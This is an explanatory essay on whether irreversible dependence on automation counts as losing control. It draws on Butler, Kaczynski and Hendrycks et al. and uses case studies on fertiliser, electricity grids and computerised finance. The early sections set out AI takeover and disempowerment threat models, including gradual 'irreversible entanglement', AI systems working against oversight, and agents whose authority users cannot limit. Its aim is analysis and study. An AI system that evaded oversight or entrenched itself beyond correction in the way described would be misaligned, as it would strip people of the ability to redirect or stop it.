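# Whether irreversible dependence on automation is itself a loss of human control

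## The claim that being unable to go back is a loss of control

In writing on the risks of artificial intelligence, "loss of control" usually refers to a machine that acts against people's wishes and resists their attempts to stop it. Some writers also apply the term to dependence that people cannot reverse. In the scenario they describe, firms, government agencies and armies come to rely on operations in which AI systems make most of the working decisions. The people who used to make those decisions leave or forget how, and after some years nobody can switch the systems off without disaster. These writers hold that people have then lost control, even if every system still does what its owners ask.

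Samuel Butler made this argument in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter that a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published on 13 June 1863. He described machines as a new kingdom of life that was developing far faster than plants or animals had. People kept giving machines more power to regulate themselves, he wrote, and would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. Parts of the letter are a joke, including a passage on the courtship of steam engines, but it ends by calling for the destruction of every machine. If anyone objected that this was no longer possible, Butler wrote, the objection "at once proves that the mischief is already done" and that human servitude has begun.

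Butler's argument is clever because it treats any doubt that people could give up their machines as evidence that they have already lost control. But it applies even to machines that decide nothing, such as the steam engines of 1863. Butler himself thought that machines would be as badly off without people as people without them, because people fed them, repaired them and built their successors. The inference rests only on the fact that people cannot go back. If that is enough, the Victorians had already lost control to their steam engines and nobody has had it since. One may accept that conclusion or take it as a sign that the inference proves too much.

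The same thought reached computer scientists through Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. In 1998 he read a preprint of a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which quoted a passage about machines that do everything better than people. The passage turned out to be by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people over 17 years. Joy (2000) reprinted it in *Wired* magazine, in *Why the future doesn’t need us*. He called Kaczynski's actions murderous and, in his view, criminally insane, but admitted that he saw some merit in the reasoning.

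In Kaczynski's scenario, people would let machines make more decisions because the results were better, without meaning to hand over power and without the machines seizing it. Society would meanwhile grow more complex, until people could no longer make the decisions that kept it running. At that stage, he wrote, the machines would be "in effective control", and people would depend on them so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide".

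Kaczynski's argument differs somewhat from Butler's because the people in his story cannot do without the machines and also cannot judge what the machines decide. In the sentence before he mentions the off switch, he says that control has passed to the machines as soon as people lose the competence to decide. A town that could not do without its waterworks and understood how to run them would fit Butler's description but not Kaczynski's. Joy did not dwell on the difference. He treated the passage as an example of unintended consequences, alongside antibiotic resistance, and the danger he singled out as new was that some technologies could copy themselves.

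Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) give a fuller version in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security, where they argue that competition drives the dependence. A firm that will not let AI guide its decisions loses ground to rivals that will, and once AI-run operations set the pace, everyone needs more AI to keep up. They call the result "irreversible entanglement", in which nobody can separate essential infrastructure and markets from AI without risking collapse, and people have lost the skills they would need to take over again. They compare this with power grids, which "cannot be shut off without immense costs". Armies also come to depend on AI, because a force without it would be no match for one that has it. Effective control ends up "in the hands of AIs" through a series of small and apparently sensible decisions, without a coup.

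The power grid is good evidence that a society can make itself unable to switch something off, but not that control then passes to that thing, since hardly anyone thinks the grid is in charge. So the conclusion must rest on something else in the passage, perhaps the lost skills, commerce moving too fast for people to understand, or the pressure from rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues do not say which of these would be enough on its own. They are also describing a scenario, and they name no firm or army that has reached the end of it.

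### The argument in steps

Set out plainly, the reasoning that these writers share runs as follows.

1. We cannot stop the system.
2. Whoever cannot stop a system cannot refuse what it does.
3. Whoever cannot refuse what a system does is not in control of it.

The conclusion that we are not in control follows from the steps. The third step is hard to dispute, since a person who must accept whatever a system produces does not control it. The second is disputed because people may still be able to change a system that nobody can stop.

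Four terms need defining. *Dependence* is a condition in which removing a system would cause serious harm because no adequate substitute is ready. *Reversion* means going back to the method people used before they adopted the system, such as manual work. *Redirection* means changing what a system does, or who runs it, while it keeps running. *Control*, the fourth, takes longer to define. Butler demanded complete reversion. The second step relies on the assumption that losing the ability to revert also means losing the ability to redirect, which the definitions do not guarantee.

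In some settings, being unable to go back does mean losing control. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies incidents in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, went wrong. It separates the ability to limit what an agent will do from the abilities to stop it midway and to reverse the result, and finds that users can easily hand over authority but have almost no way to limit it. Where a limit existed, it usually covered the whole capability, as when the design company Figma disabled an entire feature. Users who regained control generally did so from outside, through an administrator, a second device or, in one instance, police entering an apartment. If firms and ministries built their AI-run operations this way, the off switch would be their only means of control, and losing it would mean losing the power to refuse. The claim would then be true of them. But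 the incidents concern users of particular products, so they are weak evidence of how a central bank would fare, and the paper treats the missing controls as something designers can decide on before release.

Redirection also requires people who are able to do it. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) uses the term "governable dependence" for reliance that people can observe, that suits their role, and that preserves whatever human abilities the work still requires. Someone may be formally "in the loop" for years while losing the practical ability to contest a decision or recover from a bad one. The paper does not settle which abilities people should keep, but the concept allows for people to depend heavily on a system and still govern it, a possibility that Butler's inference excludes.

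### What control is, and whose

Writers on loss of control have been slow to define control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) looked for a common, clear definition of loss of control in the AI literature and in other safety-critical industries, and did not find enough to support one. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control itself as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, or "set and get goals" for short. The goals must not be a foregone conclusion, so nobody controls the sunrise, and luck does not count, so winning the lottery is not control. In their example, a farmer who brings in a great harvest but cannot cook still goes hungry. Control in this sense is a matter of what people can get done, and power over a particular machine is at most a means to it.

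On this definition dependence and control can sit together quite comfortably. A hospital with electricity can set and reach goals that a hospital without it cannot. Chin and colleagues list four things that anyone in control must have:

- the ability to set goals and to reset them;
- a working control loop, the repeated cycle of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and acting on it;
- enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way;
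- sufficient agreement between the goals of the parts and those of the whole.

An off switch is not on the list. It would count as one way of acting among several.

The word "attainable" is a weakness in the definition, though. If dependence puts an older way of life out of reach, going back is no longer an attainable goal, so failing to achieve it no longer counts against anybody's control. Read literally, the definition would let a society lose one option after another and remain in full control of whatever was left. Chin and colleagues partly guard against that by treating the inability to change a goal, or to set goals at all in some domain, as a loss of control in its own right. A defender of Butler can therefore argue that people who cannot give up their machines have lost the ability to reset one very large goal. That argument is better than the one in the letter, but more modest,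 since it only shows the loss of one goal.

Chin and colleagues add that control always belongs to someone and holds at some level. A retailer that no longer decides its own stock orders may still decide what business it is in. One party can also keep control while another loses it, and the "we" in the first step obscures this. In the second branch of Kaczynski's passage, people keep control of the large systems, but those people are a tiny elite and everyone else is at their mercy. Chin and colleagues also hold that humans can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. So Hendrycks and colleagues need a separate argument to get from people being on the periphery of their own economy to AIs being in control.

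### How final is "cannot"?

The first step has a difficulty too. "We cannot stop the system" may describe any of three conditions.

A change should be called *irreversible* only if undoing it is impossible or ruinous, not if it is merely expensive or difficult. Boiling an egg is impossible to undo. Starting insulin is ruinous to undo for a person with type 1 diabetes, who can stop taking it but would die. The same patient can still redirect the treatment by changing the dose, the supplier or the doctor. Selling a house is not irreversible in this sense, because a couple who regret it can buy a similar one if they pay the fees and put up with a few bad months.

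Butler's imagined objector calls going back "impossible", but adds "under the present condition of human affairs", which makes it sound ruinous rather than physically impossible. Kaczynski's "suicide" plainly means ruin. Hendrycks and colleagues first describe a risk of collapse, then immense costs, and finally a price that grows more and more prohibitive. These differences matter because trained staff and a spare system can make a ruinous exit merely expensive, but no preparation can undo a physically irreversible change, such as breaking an egg.

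Controllers may also be able to shut a system down but unwilling to do so, which an outsider may find hard to distinguish from inability. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a method of accident analysis to AI, describes controllers who recognise that they ought to take a system offline but will not. Revenue, an essential service, or the reputation of whoever approved the system may depend on it.

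Official definitions of loss of control have changed on how hard control must be to regain. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead required that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible", and Gruetzemacher (2026) adopts this version in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. He separates the two cases because an extremely costly recovery calls for a response plan, while a loss with no possible recovery can only be prevented. He counts overdependence on AI as an "accidental" loss of control and lists three signs of it, which need not appear together: lost survival skills, lost control over infrastructure, and a collective inability to decide on a shutdown.

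Both editions of the report set two conditions, that the systems are operating outside anyone's control and that recovery is difficult. Butler infers the first condition from the second, which leaves only one test.

Research has so far done little to show whether being unable to go back can be treated as a loss of control. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 empirical studies and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence's quality, not a probability. But they examined only active loss of control, in which an AI system works against human oversight, and set aside the passive kind, in which people delegate important decisions that then become too complex or opaque to oversee. Dependence belongs with the passive kind, and even there the problem is opacity, which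 Kaczynski complained about more than Butler did.

Sceptics reply that modern societies also could not give up electricity, synthetic fertiliser or computerised finance without disaster, and that few people say they have lost control to any of them. They argue that control is the power to change how a system works and who runs it, and that people can keep this power long after they can no longer do without the system.

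In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of failure modes, Sienicki and Sienicki (October 2026) agree with the sceptics that dependence alone does not amount to permanent disempowerment. People must also permanently lose their influence and any realistic means of restoring it. But Sienicki and Sienicki give little weight to formal authority, and ask instead whether delegation "remains reversible in practice". An organisation can keep the legal right and physical access to shut a system down, yet become less and less able to act because it has no workable alternative. Even a successful shutdown of one component may leave the wider process running.

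"Reversible" can mean two things here. It can mean that people could return to the old method, and dependence on electricity is not reversible in that sense. It can also mean what Sienicki and Sienicki describe elsewhere, that people keep "replacement options" and institutions that can revise the arrangement. By that standard, a society's dependence on electricity can be reversible even if the society cannot live without electricity.

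## Electricity and industrial farming: what can no longer be undone

When a town first installed electric light, it could have gone back to gas the following winter, because the gasworks and the lamplighters were still there. Fifty years later it could not, although nobody had decided to give up the option. Electricity and synthetic fertiliser both displaced older methods in this gradual way, and abandoning either now would be ruinous.

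### How an old method disappears

Irreversible dependence usually begins with growth, as a new method produces more than the old one and people come to need the extra. *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (Erisman et al., 2008) estimates that a hectare of arable land supported 1.9 people in 1908 and 4.3 in 2008, mainly because of synthetic nitrogen fertiliser. A farmer who gave up the fertiliser in 1920 would have had a poor harvest, but if all farmers gave it up now, they could not feed everyone alive, however skilled and willing they were.

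Meanwhile, people get rid of the old equipment because it costs money to keep and earns nothing. On farms, much of that equipment was working animals. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) models what farmers could grow if industry stopped and cattle had to replace tractors. A draft animal can typically work 7.4 hectares, but the paper assumes only 5 because modern cattle are not bred for ploughing.

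Young people do not train for a trade that offers no jobs, so its skills last only as long as the people who already have them. A skill can seem safe for a generation and then vanish within a few years as its last practitioners retire.

People also design other things around the new technology. A twenty-storey block of flats needs lifts and pumped water, and modern rice varieties need plenty of nitrogen. Eventually, giving up one technology means also giving up the others that depend on it.

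Finally, anyone who goes back alone has to compete with those who don't. A mill owner who returned to the waterwheel would have to match the prices of electric mills. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on this pressure when they argue that firms cannot keep AI out of their decisions and stay competitive. The pressure would disappear if everybody went back together, but the other obstacles would remain.

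People can repair some of these losses with enough time and money. Factories could make ploughs again, and farmers could learn to use them. Population growth is harder to deal with, because no amount of training would make the old farming methods feed a population that has outgrown them.

The American historian Thomas Hughes called a related process "technological momentum". Society can shape a young technology fairly easily. As the technology matures, it gains factories, along with specialists, investors and customers who have reasons to keep it going in the same direction, and it begins to shape society in turn. Hughes meant this as a compromise between two older views: that technology determines how society develops, and that society decides what becomes of technology. He thought each was roughly right about a different stage.

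His early example, in a 1969 article, came from the industry that first made synthetic fertiliser. German chemists had learned to combine hydrogen with other substances at high pressure to make ammonia. After the First World War their firm still had the plants and the specialists but had lost its wartime market, so it turned the technique to making methanol and then petrol from coal. The petrol was too expensive to sell without help, and in 1933 the firm, by then part of IG Farben, made an agreement with the Nazi government that guaranteed the petrol's price.

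Momentum concerns how hard a system is to steer, while irreversibility concerns how hard it is to leave. If Hughes is right, systems tend to become harder to redirect during the same years that societies lose the ability to go back, which gives Butler's side some support. But Hughes thought that even a system with great momentum could change course when several of its parts came under pressure at once.

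### What synthetic nitrogen does

Plants need nitrogen to grow, and a shortage of it often limits harvests. Air is 78 per cent nitrogen, but most plants cannot use it in that form because its atoms are tightly bound in pairs. Peas, beans and other legumes are exceptions. Farmers used to rely on legumes, manure and crop waste to supply nitrogen to the soil, and some bought guano from Peru or saltpetre from Chile.

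In 1908 the German chemist Fritz Haber patented a way to make ammonia, a form of nitrogen that plants can use, by reacting nitrogen from the air with hydrogen at high pressure and temperature. Carl Bosch then scaled the process up for industry. Farmers now spread about 100 million tonnes of nitrogen made this way each year.

Erisman et al. estimate that synthetic nitrogen fed 44 per cent of the world's population in 2000 and 48 per cent in 2008. These figures depend on the assumption that better seed, machinery and other improvements would have raised farm productivity by 20 per cent between 1950 and 2000 even without synthetic nitrogen. The geographer Vaclav Smil estimated about 40 per cent for the end of the century, and Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* (2017) puts the usual estimates at 40 to 50 per cent. About half of humanity is a fair summary, though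 nobody can know the exact share.

Manure could not replace synthetic fertiliser. It returns nitrogen to the fields but does not add any new nitrogen, and according to Our World in Data, farmers today have as much manure as they do only because their animals eat feed grown with synthetic fertiliser. Legumes do add nitrogen, but they yield less than cereals, and most people do not want to eat mainly beans.

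Farmers could manage with much less synthetic nitrogen than they use, though they could not manage with none. Of the 100 million tonnes of nitrogen that went into farming in 2005, people ate only 17 million in crops, dairy products and meat, according to Erisman et al. Much of the rest escaped into air and water. Richer countries also use a lot of nitrogen to grow feed for livestock.

Moersdorf and colleagues estimated how crop yields would change if industrial inputs disappeared. In their scenario, a solar storm, a nuclear detonation high in the atmosphere, a cyber-attack or an extreme pandemic disables electricity grids worldwide. In the first year, electric irrigation pumps no longer work, but farmers still have fuel for their tractors and roughly a tenth of the usual fertiliser and pesticide, all of which are gone by the second year.

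| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield once stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |

Soybeans do fairly well at first because they are legumes, but suffer badly when the tractors stop. Losses also depend on how industrialised a region is. North America and Oceania lose almost 48 per cent in the second phase, while Africa loses about 26 per cent on average, with little difference between the phases.

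These figures are probably too low. The model compares places that already use different amounts of fertiliser, machinery and other inputs, and it leaves out improved crop varieties because suitable global data did not exist. It also assumes that transport still works to some extent. Farmers who plough with oxen today know how to do it, so their yields overstate what an Iowa maize grower would manage in his first year with oxen. However, the food available to people need not fall as much as yields, since they could eat much of the maize and soya now fed to animals.

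### Sri Lanka's attempt to go back

Sri Lanka tried to give up synthetic fertiliser in 2021. *On the feasibility of an agricultural revolution* (Drechsel, Madhuwanthi et al., 2025) gives the fullest account. President Gotabaya Rajapaksa announced the ban on 22 April, the cabinet confirmed it on 27 April, and the Ministry of Finance put it into law on 6 May with immediate effect. Official policy since 2007 had been to reduce chemical fertiliser gradually. In September 2020 the agriculture minister was still talking of increasing organic fertiliser by up to 30 per cent over three years.

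The government said it was protecting public health, citing a kidney disease of unknown cause in farming areas. Drechsel and colleagues found hardly any evidence that farm chemicals caused the disease. The government was also running out of foreign currency, and fertiliser imports and subsidies cost it about $400 million a year.

The ban applied to imports, so farmers could keep using stock already in the country. According to the Daily FT, a Sri Lankan business newspaper, the regulation also let in shipments already at sea by 5 May and allowed some products under special licence. At the end of July the Finance Ministry moved nitrogen, phosphate and potassium fertilisers from the banned list to the licensed list, but Samaraweera (2021) reported that the Treasury secretary denied any plan to resume bulk imports. The ban also covered pesticides, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of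 the missing fertiliser.

By 2021 little remained of the older way of growing rice. Traditional varieties covered less than 1 per cent of the paddy area, and two-thirds of rice farmers relied entirely on chemical fertiliser. Governments had subsidised the fertiliser since 1962, originally to persuade farmers to plant new varieties that responded well to it. About 27 licensed producers made organic fertiliser, and the largest could perhaps supply a fifth of the paddy area.

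Compost is also very bulky. A farmer needs about 2.4 tonnes of good compost to replace 100 kilograms of urea, the usual nitrogen fertiliser, and the compost takes up some 50 times the space. In one survey that Drechsel and colleagues cite, the share of rice farmers using organic fertiliser rose from 13 to 89 per cent, but 95 per cent of those who began making compost could not produce the recommended minimum of 5 tonnes a hectare. The government looked abroad for more, but rejected a 99,000-ton order of seaweed compost from China because of worries about microbes.

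The main rice season, Maha, runs from September to March. In the season after the ban, average yields fell by 33.76 per cent on a record harvested area, according to official statistics in the Daily Mirror's *National average rice yield hits nearly 50-year-low in Maha season*. A later ministry review put the yield at 2,853 kilograms a hectare, according to the Daily FT's *Over 3,000 kilos paddy cultivation in 2022 Yala season*. Drechsel and colleagues give the official fall as 36 per cent and cite an analysis that found yields 32 per cent below those of the previous nine years and could not attribute the drop to the weather. Farmers reported losing 53 per cent, but a loss of about a third seems the safer estimate.

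Tea production fell by 18 per cent. The government had to import 800,000 tons of rice and animal feed, which cost more than the $400 million it usually spent on fertiliser.

The government lifted the fertiliser ban on 24 November 2021, under pressure from the plantations and before the main rice harvest was in. *Chemical fertiliser imports permitted again* (Samaraweera, 2021) reported that the agriculture minister insisted the government's green farming policy had not changed. But by then neither the state nor private importers could find the foreign currency to buy much fertiliser. In the smaller 2022 season, farmers at first planted only 248,000 hectares. The Daily FT reported that they planted 512,000 after the government brought in 65,500 tonnes of urea on Indian credit. According to *Impact of fertiliser ban* (Dullewe, 2024), yields had still not fully recovered three years after the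 repeal.

The episode is a poor test of what a well-prepared country could do, because Sri Lanka was close to bankruptcy, gave its farmers no notice and banned pesticides at the same time. So Drechsel and colleagues also worked out what a gradual transition from 2021 to 2025 might have achieved, with far more lorries collecting food waste and almost every septic tank contributing to compost. Even that would not have supplied enough nitrogen for the rice crop alone. Making up the shortfall with the imported organic products the government had considered would have cost more than its usual urea bill.

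This suggests that growth was the main obstacle and that better planning would have softened the failure without preventing it. The calculation treats nitrogen from compost as if it worked as quickly as nitrogen from urea, which favours the organic side. Bhutan started from a better position, with more than 80 per cent of its farms already using no synthetic chemicals, and still failed to become fully organic in nearly 20 years. But reversion may be feasible for particular crops. Coconut plantations had the best chance of going fully organic, because they lie near the towns that produce the waste and compost suits a long-lived crop.

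Sri Lanka's agriculture department now recommends a mixture of 70 per cent chemical and 30 per cent organic fertiliser, which is close to what the minister proposed in 2020.

### What a long blackout takes away

A country that loses its electricity is in trouble within hours, while one that loses its fertiliser has until the next harvest to find more. Without electricity, lifts, trains, traffic lights, shop tills and most home internet connections stop at once. Mobile phone masts run on batteries for a few hours. Taps run dry wherever water reaches people by electric pump, and petrol stations cannot pump fuel out of their tanks.

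Hospitals and other essential services have diesel generators, but these need fuel deliveries. Each backup tends to rely on something else that also needs electricity, so the second and third days of a blackout are worse than the first. In 2011 the German parliament's Office of Technology Assessment studied what would happen if a large region lost power for days. It judged that health care would be seriously impaired within 24 hours, and that after a few days the authorities could no longer guarantee essential supplies everywhere.

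There is little experience beyond that. Moersdorf and colleagues note that the largest transformers are often made to order and take 12 to 24 months to replace, so a disaster that destroyed many of them could keep the power off for years. Farms would lose their electric pumps immediately and their tractors after about a year.

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was much shorter, but it was the most severe in Europe for more than 20 years. It began at 12:33. The *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, reconstructs it almost second by second. The 49-member panel included national regulators, and its leaders came from Austria and Hungary, which the blackout did not affect.

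The problem was that the voltage rose too high. Alternating-current grids carry reactive power, which does no useful work but affects the voltage. Lightly loaded lines produce it and raise the voltage. Generators and large coils called shunt reactors can absorb it to bring the voltage down.

Earlier that day the French and Spanish operators had noticed oscillations in the grid and damped them successfully. Their measures left the lines more lightly loaded, so the voltage rose, although it stayed within the permitted range. Then generators began to disconnect:

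- at 12:32:57, 355 megawatts in Granada;
- at 12:33:16, 727 megawatts in Badajoz;
- at 12:33:17, 928 megawatts across five provinces.

Each disconnection removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the first of the listed failures, the lines to France and Morocco had disconnected too.

The automatic defences worked as designed but did not help. They disconnected customers, which can rescue a grid that is short of power but does not lower excessive voltage. Operators had connected about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity, but they switched the reactors by hand and had no time to connect the rest. Nobody controlled the Iberian grid for those seconds, because the cascade moved faster than the operators could respond. Spain's dependence on electricity did not cause this loss of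 control, but it made the failure much more serious.

Restarting a dead grid is slow because most power stations need outside electricity before they can produce any. Operators begin with stations that can start on their own and with power from neighbouring countries, then reconnect the network piece by piece. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

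ENTSO-E (2026) attributes the Iberian blackout to many factors acting together. Many wind and solar plants in Spain could not respond to changes in voltage, because the rules required them to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output. Some conventional plants absorbed less than the rules required and were not penalized. Spain also allowed voltage on its 400-kilovolt network to rise to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little margin before generators disconnected to protect themselves. ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, said the problem was voltage control, not renewables, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026).

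The panel recommended better voltage control, different protection settings and more testing of the plants that restart the grid. All of these are forms of redirection, and ENTSO-E describes the solutions as "already technically feasible". People can therefore still change the grid, which is reassuring, but they may be slow to do so, since the remedies were also available before the blackout.

### What stayed open to decision

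Britain has changed its electricity supply far more thoroughly than the panel proposed for Spain. Coal had fuelled its public power stations since 1882, and in 2012 it still provided 39 per cent of the United Kingdom's electricity. The last coal-fired station, Ratcliffe-on-Soar in Nottinghamshire, stopped generating on 30 September 2024. The grid stayed on throughout, and most customers would not have noticed.

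Several pressures combined, much as Hughes would have expected. European pollution rules forced some of the older plants to close. From April 2013 a national minimum price on carbon emissions made coal expensive compared with gas, while subsidies brought in wind power. In November 2015 the government proposed to end coal power by 2025, and in 2021 it moved the deadline forward to October 2024. Britain remained as dependent on electricity as before, but chose to generate it differently.

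Governments have also reduced pollution from fertiliser without giving up fertiliser itself. The Nitrates Directive, which European governments adopted in December 1991, requires them to limit the nitrogen that runs off farms into water. In areas at risk, farmers may not normally spread more than 170 kilograms of nitrogen from manure per hectare each year.

Denmark had begun earlier, in the mid-1980s, and went further by setting nitrogen quotas for farms. Dalgaard and colleagues (2014), in *Policies for agricultural nitrogen management*, found that the country's average nitrogen surplus, the nitrogen that farms take in but do not turn into produce, fell from about 170 kilograms a hectare to below 100 in 30 years. Nitrogen leaching from the soil halved. Danish farmers kept up production and still buy synthetic fertiliser.

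Redirection can be hard even where it is possible. Even in Britain, the Treasury froze its part of the carbon price from 2016 after complaints from industry. Britain had also replaced much of its coal power with gas, another fossil fuel, and when gas was scarce in the winter of 2022–23, the government paid to keep several coal units on standby. Germany passed a law in 2020 that allows coal power until 2038, and promised the operators of its lignite mines and plants €4.35 billion in compensation.

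Fertiliser rules have met more resistance. In 2018, nearly 27 years after the Nitrates Directive, the European Court of Justice ruled that Germany had failed to tighten its controls as the law required. Sri Lanka's governments subsidised fertiliser for decades despite the cost, except for a few years in the 1990s when they could not afford to. The subsidies encouraged farmers to use too much fertiliser.

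The Netherlands has had the hardest time cutting nitrogen pollution. Its highest administrative court struck down the system for permitting nitrogen emissions in May 2019, and in June 2022 the government published plans to halve emissions by 2030, which would have meant far fewer livestock in some areas. Farmers blocked motorways with tractors. The provinces were supposed to carry out the plans, but in March 2023 a new party that opposed them won the most votes in the provincial elections. Danish farming depended on nitrogen just as heavily, so dependence alone does not explain the deadlock. The Dutch government had put off the change until it required many farmers to give up their livelihoods, and by then farmers had enough political power to stop it.

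## Computerised finance: decisions faster than people can follow

Electricity and fertiliser took over physical work, but people still decided how much of each to use. In finance, computers took over the clerical work first and many of the decisions later. A fund that wants to sell a large holding now usually gives the order to a program, which splits it up and chooses when to sell each part. Other programs decide whether to buy, and a trade between them can take less than a thousandth of a second. People therefore depend on computers to keep the market's records and to do much of its trading.

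### The paperwork crisis

In the 1960s, someone selling shares handed over a signed and notarised paper certificate. The buyer sent it to the company's transfer agent, usually a bank, which recorded the new owner and issued a new certificate. *Certificates and Computers* (Wells, 2000) found that one transaction could take as many as 68 steps. Certificates for more than 100 shares were rare, so someone who bought 500 shares usually received five certificates. Some brokers had computers, but most relied on clerks.

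In 1965 the New York Stock Exchange traded five million shares a day and commissioned a forecast, which put the figure at ten million by 1975. Trading reached ten million in 1967 and passed twelve million in 1968. The trading floor coped, but the brokers' back offices fell behind. In May 1968 the exchange estimated that its members employed 28,000 clerical workers and needed 9,000 more. About half the clerks left each year, and at one firm some had to work standing up. Brokers had five days to deliver the certificates for a trade, and by December 1968 the overdue securities were worth $4.12 billion. Lehman Brothers discovered that it held $473 million of securities whose owners it could not trace.

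The exchanges first responded by closing every Wednesday from June until the end of 1968 so that the clerks could catch up. On the day after the first closure, investors traded a record 21.35 million shares in New York, according to Time's *Wall Street*. William Jaenike, who later ran the industry's securities depository, recalled in *The Story of The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation* that "all it did was push the volume into the remaining trading days and hours."

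By the end of the year most firms had decided to buy computers, and many botched the change. Wells describes brokers who stopped keeping manual records as soon as the new machine was running, and a few who dismissed their senior clerks because they were the most expensive. When the machine then failed, as it usually did at first, the firm had a large gap in its books. McDonnell & Co. spent $3 million on a system that did not work, and by late 1968 it had 4,500 errors in its customers' accounts. These firms had abandoned the old method before they had a working replacement. By the end of 1970 nearly a sixth of the country's brokerage firms had gone out of business, although a falling market also caused much of the damage.

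The New York exchange finally solved the problem by leaving the certificates where they were. In February 1969 it opened the Central Certificate Service, which stored brokers' certificates and recorded each change of ownership in its own books. The service had to stop accepting new deposits within weeks and did not fully resume until August. State laws that required paper certificates took years to change. But by 1971 the service's managers estimated that it had cut the number of certificates brokers handled by 75 per cent. Its successor, DTCC, now safeguards about 90 per cent of all American securities. During the crash of October 1987 the exchange traded 608 million shares in a day, and the major brokers' back offices had no significant breakdowns, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computers Sped Trades Despite Crisis Volume*.

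### How many clerks the old method would need

Investors in the United States traded an average of 20.2 billion shares a day in the second quarter of 2026, according to the *Quarterly Report* (2026) from SIFMA, the securities industry's trade body. A rough calculation shows how many clerks it would take to handle that volume on paper.

In 1968 the members of the New York Stock Exchange needed 37,000 clerks and were 9,000 short. The exchange traded about 13 million shares a day, but the same clerks also processed trades from other markets. According to Time, the American Stock Exchange traded between 4.6 and 8 million shares a day early that year, so 6 million is a reasonable guess. Wells thinks dealers trading by telephone probably handled about as many as the American Stock Exchange, although nobody counted. The total is then about 25 million shares a day, or roughly 1,500 clerks needed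 for every million shares.

At that rate, 20.2 billion shares would require about 30 million clerks, more than a sixth of the American workforce. If the 37,000 clerks had handled only the New York exchange's own trades, the estimate would be 57 million. Using a quieter month changes the estimate less, since Rosenblatt's *US Securities Volumes* (2026) gives 16.38 billion shares a day for August 2026, which would require about 24 million clerks.

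The calculation assumes that each share creates as much paperwork as it did in 1968 and that a larger office is no more efficient than a small one. It also assumes that people would trade as much as they do now, but much of today's volume exists only because trading is so cheap, and it would disappear if each trade again took dozens of clerical steps. Farming is different, because people would still need to eat if the fertiliser ran out. An economy could survive with a smaller and slower stock market, as America's did in 1968.

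Computerised ownership records are harder to give up than the trading volume. Most investors' ownership of their shares now consists of entries in the computers of brokers and DTCC, and a country that lost those entries would have no paper certificates to consult. It could return to paper only by printing certificates from the computer records.

### The Flash Crash

The computers that brokers bought in 1968 kept accounts, and people still decided what to buy and sell. By 2010 computers were making many of those decisions. On 6 May that year, when share prices were already falling, a mutual fund company tried to protect itself against further losses by selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the company used a program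 that sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

That rule had a serious flaw. Many of the buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, and they soon began selling the contracts to one another. All this trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. The main events, in New York time, were these:

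- 2:32: the program starts to sell.
- 2:41 to 2:45: the futures fall by about 5 per cent.
- 2:45:28: the futures exchange's computers pause trading for five seconds, after which the futures begin to recover.
- 2:47:54: shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, trade at one cent.
- About 3:00: most prices are back near where they were before the plunge.

Duffy (2010), the exchange's chairman, told a Senate committee that the pause came after the price dropped 12.75 points in about half a second, on the sale of only 1,100 contracts. The exchange's system stopped trading without a person ordering it, because it was programmed to do so when the price was about to move too far at once. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, argued that the pause gave buyers time to come back. The fund could have switched off its own program at any point but let it run until about 2:51, when it had sold everything.

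The pause did not cover shares, which trade on other exchanges. The New York exchange had its own mechanism for slowing trading in a share that fell too fast, and used it on Accenture at 2:46:10. But CME Group found that orders then went to other exchanges, which had fewer buyers and different rules. Some matched placeholder bids of a cent, which dealers had posted without expecting anyone to accept them.

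In their final report, staff of the SEC and the CFTC, which regulate American stock and futures markets respectively, counted more than 20,000 trades at prices over 60 per cent away from those of moments before. Some were at a cent or less, and others were as high as $100,000. The exchanges cancelled these trades, but anyone who had sold at half price had to accept the loss. The main share indices closed about 3 per cent down.

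The regulators published that report on 30 September, almost five months after a fall that took minutes. Some people doubted its emphasis on one fund, whose 75,000 contracts were just over 1 per cent of the 5.7 million traded that day. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with helping to cause the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year to fraud and to placing such orders.

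### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares, had much more time to intervene in August 2012 but used it badly. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong.

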